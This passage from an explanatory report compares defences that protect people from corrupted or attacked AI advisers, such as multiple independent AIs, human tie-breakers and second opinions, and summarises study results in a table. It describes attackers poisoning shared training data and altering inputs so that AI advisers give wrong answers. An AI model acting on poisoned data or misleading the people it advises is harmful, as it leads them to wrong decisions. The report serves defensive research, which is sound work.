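One uncorrupted AI that disagrees with two corrupted ones may therefore protect people from them. Some of the difference could arise because cases that mislead all three AIs are probably harder for people too. The AIs also learned from the same 500 cases, so an attacker who tampered with that data could have corrupted all of them at once. To protect people reliably, the AIs need different training data, inputs and people in charge of them.

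### When a second person breaks the tie

The tie-breaking arrangement that Berger tested was on average 4.45 percentage points more accurate than ordinary advice across the ten datasets. It was 10.4 points more accurate when the AI was right, but 11.9 points less accurate when the AI was wrong.

An attacker tries to create more of those wrong answers. If the two differences stayed the same, the tie-breaker arrangement would be worse once the AI's accuracy fell below about 53%. This conflicts with the earlier worked example, where the tie-breaker gave more protection under attack. That example assumed that people follow 80% of the advice, but in these datasets people who disagreed with wrong AI advice kept their own answer 80% of the time. The second person rejected the AI's wrong answer in only 47% of such cases.

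The result under a real attack could be better than these figures. The AI's natural mistakes tend to be on cases that people also find hard, so the second person often makes the same mistake. If an attacker alters only the AI's copy of an easy scan, the second person should usually read the scan correctly.

### The defences compared

The results below come from different tasks and measures, so they do not rank the defences.

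| Defence | Attack it could address | Test subjects | Attacker present? | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hardening with a gradient penalty | Altered inputs | A game-playing agent | Yes, altered inputs | Needed alterations 1.81 times as large |
| Criticality estimates | Errors at critical moments | A game-playing agent | No | Lowest 5% of safety margins covered 47% of losses |
| DASH | Compromised members | Simulated team | Yes, simulated | Over 80% mission success against about 10% for the baseline, in the hardest vulnerability test |
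| Trust-adaptive explanations | Misplaced trust or distrust | Lay people and doctors | No | Up to 38% less inappropriate reliance and 20% better accuracy at extreme trust levels |
| Second opinion, always shown | Wrong advice | 944 online workers | No | Less over-reliance, more under-reliance, no overall gain in accuracy |
| Second opinion on request | Wrong advice | 336 online workers | No | Less over-reliance without more under-reliance for some of those who asked |
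| Three AI advisers | One corrupted adviser | 260 people across panel sizes | No | Better than one AI in two of three tasks |
| Independent answers with a human tie-breaker | Wrong advice | Existing data from 1,229 people | No | 4.45 points better overall, 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong |
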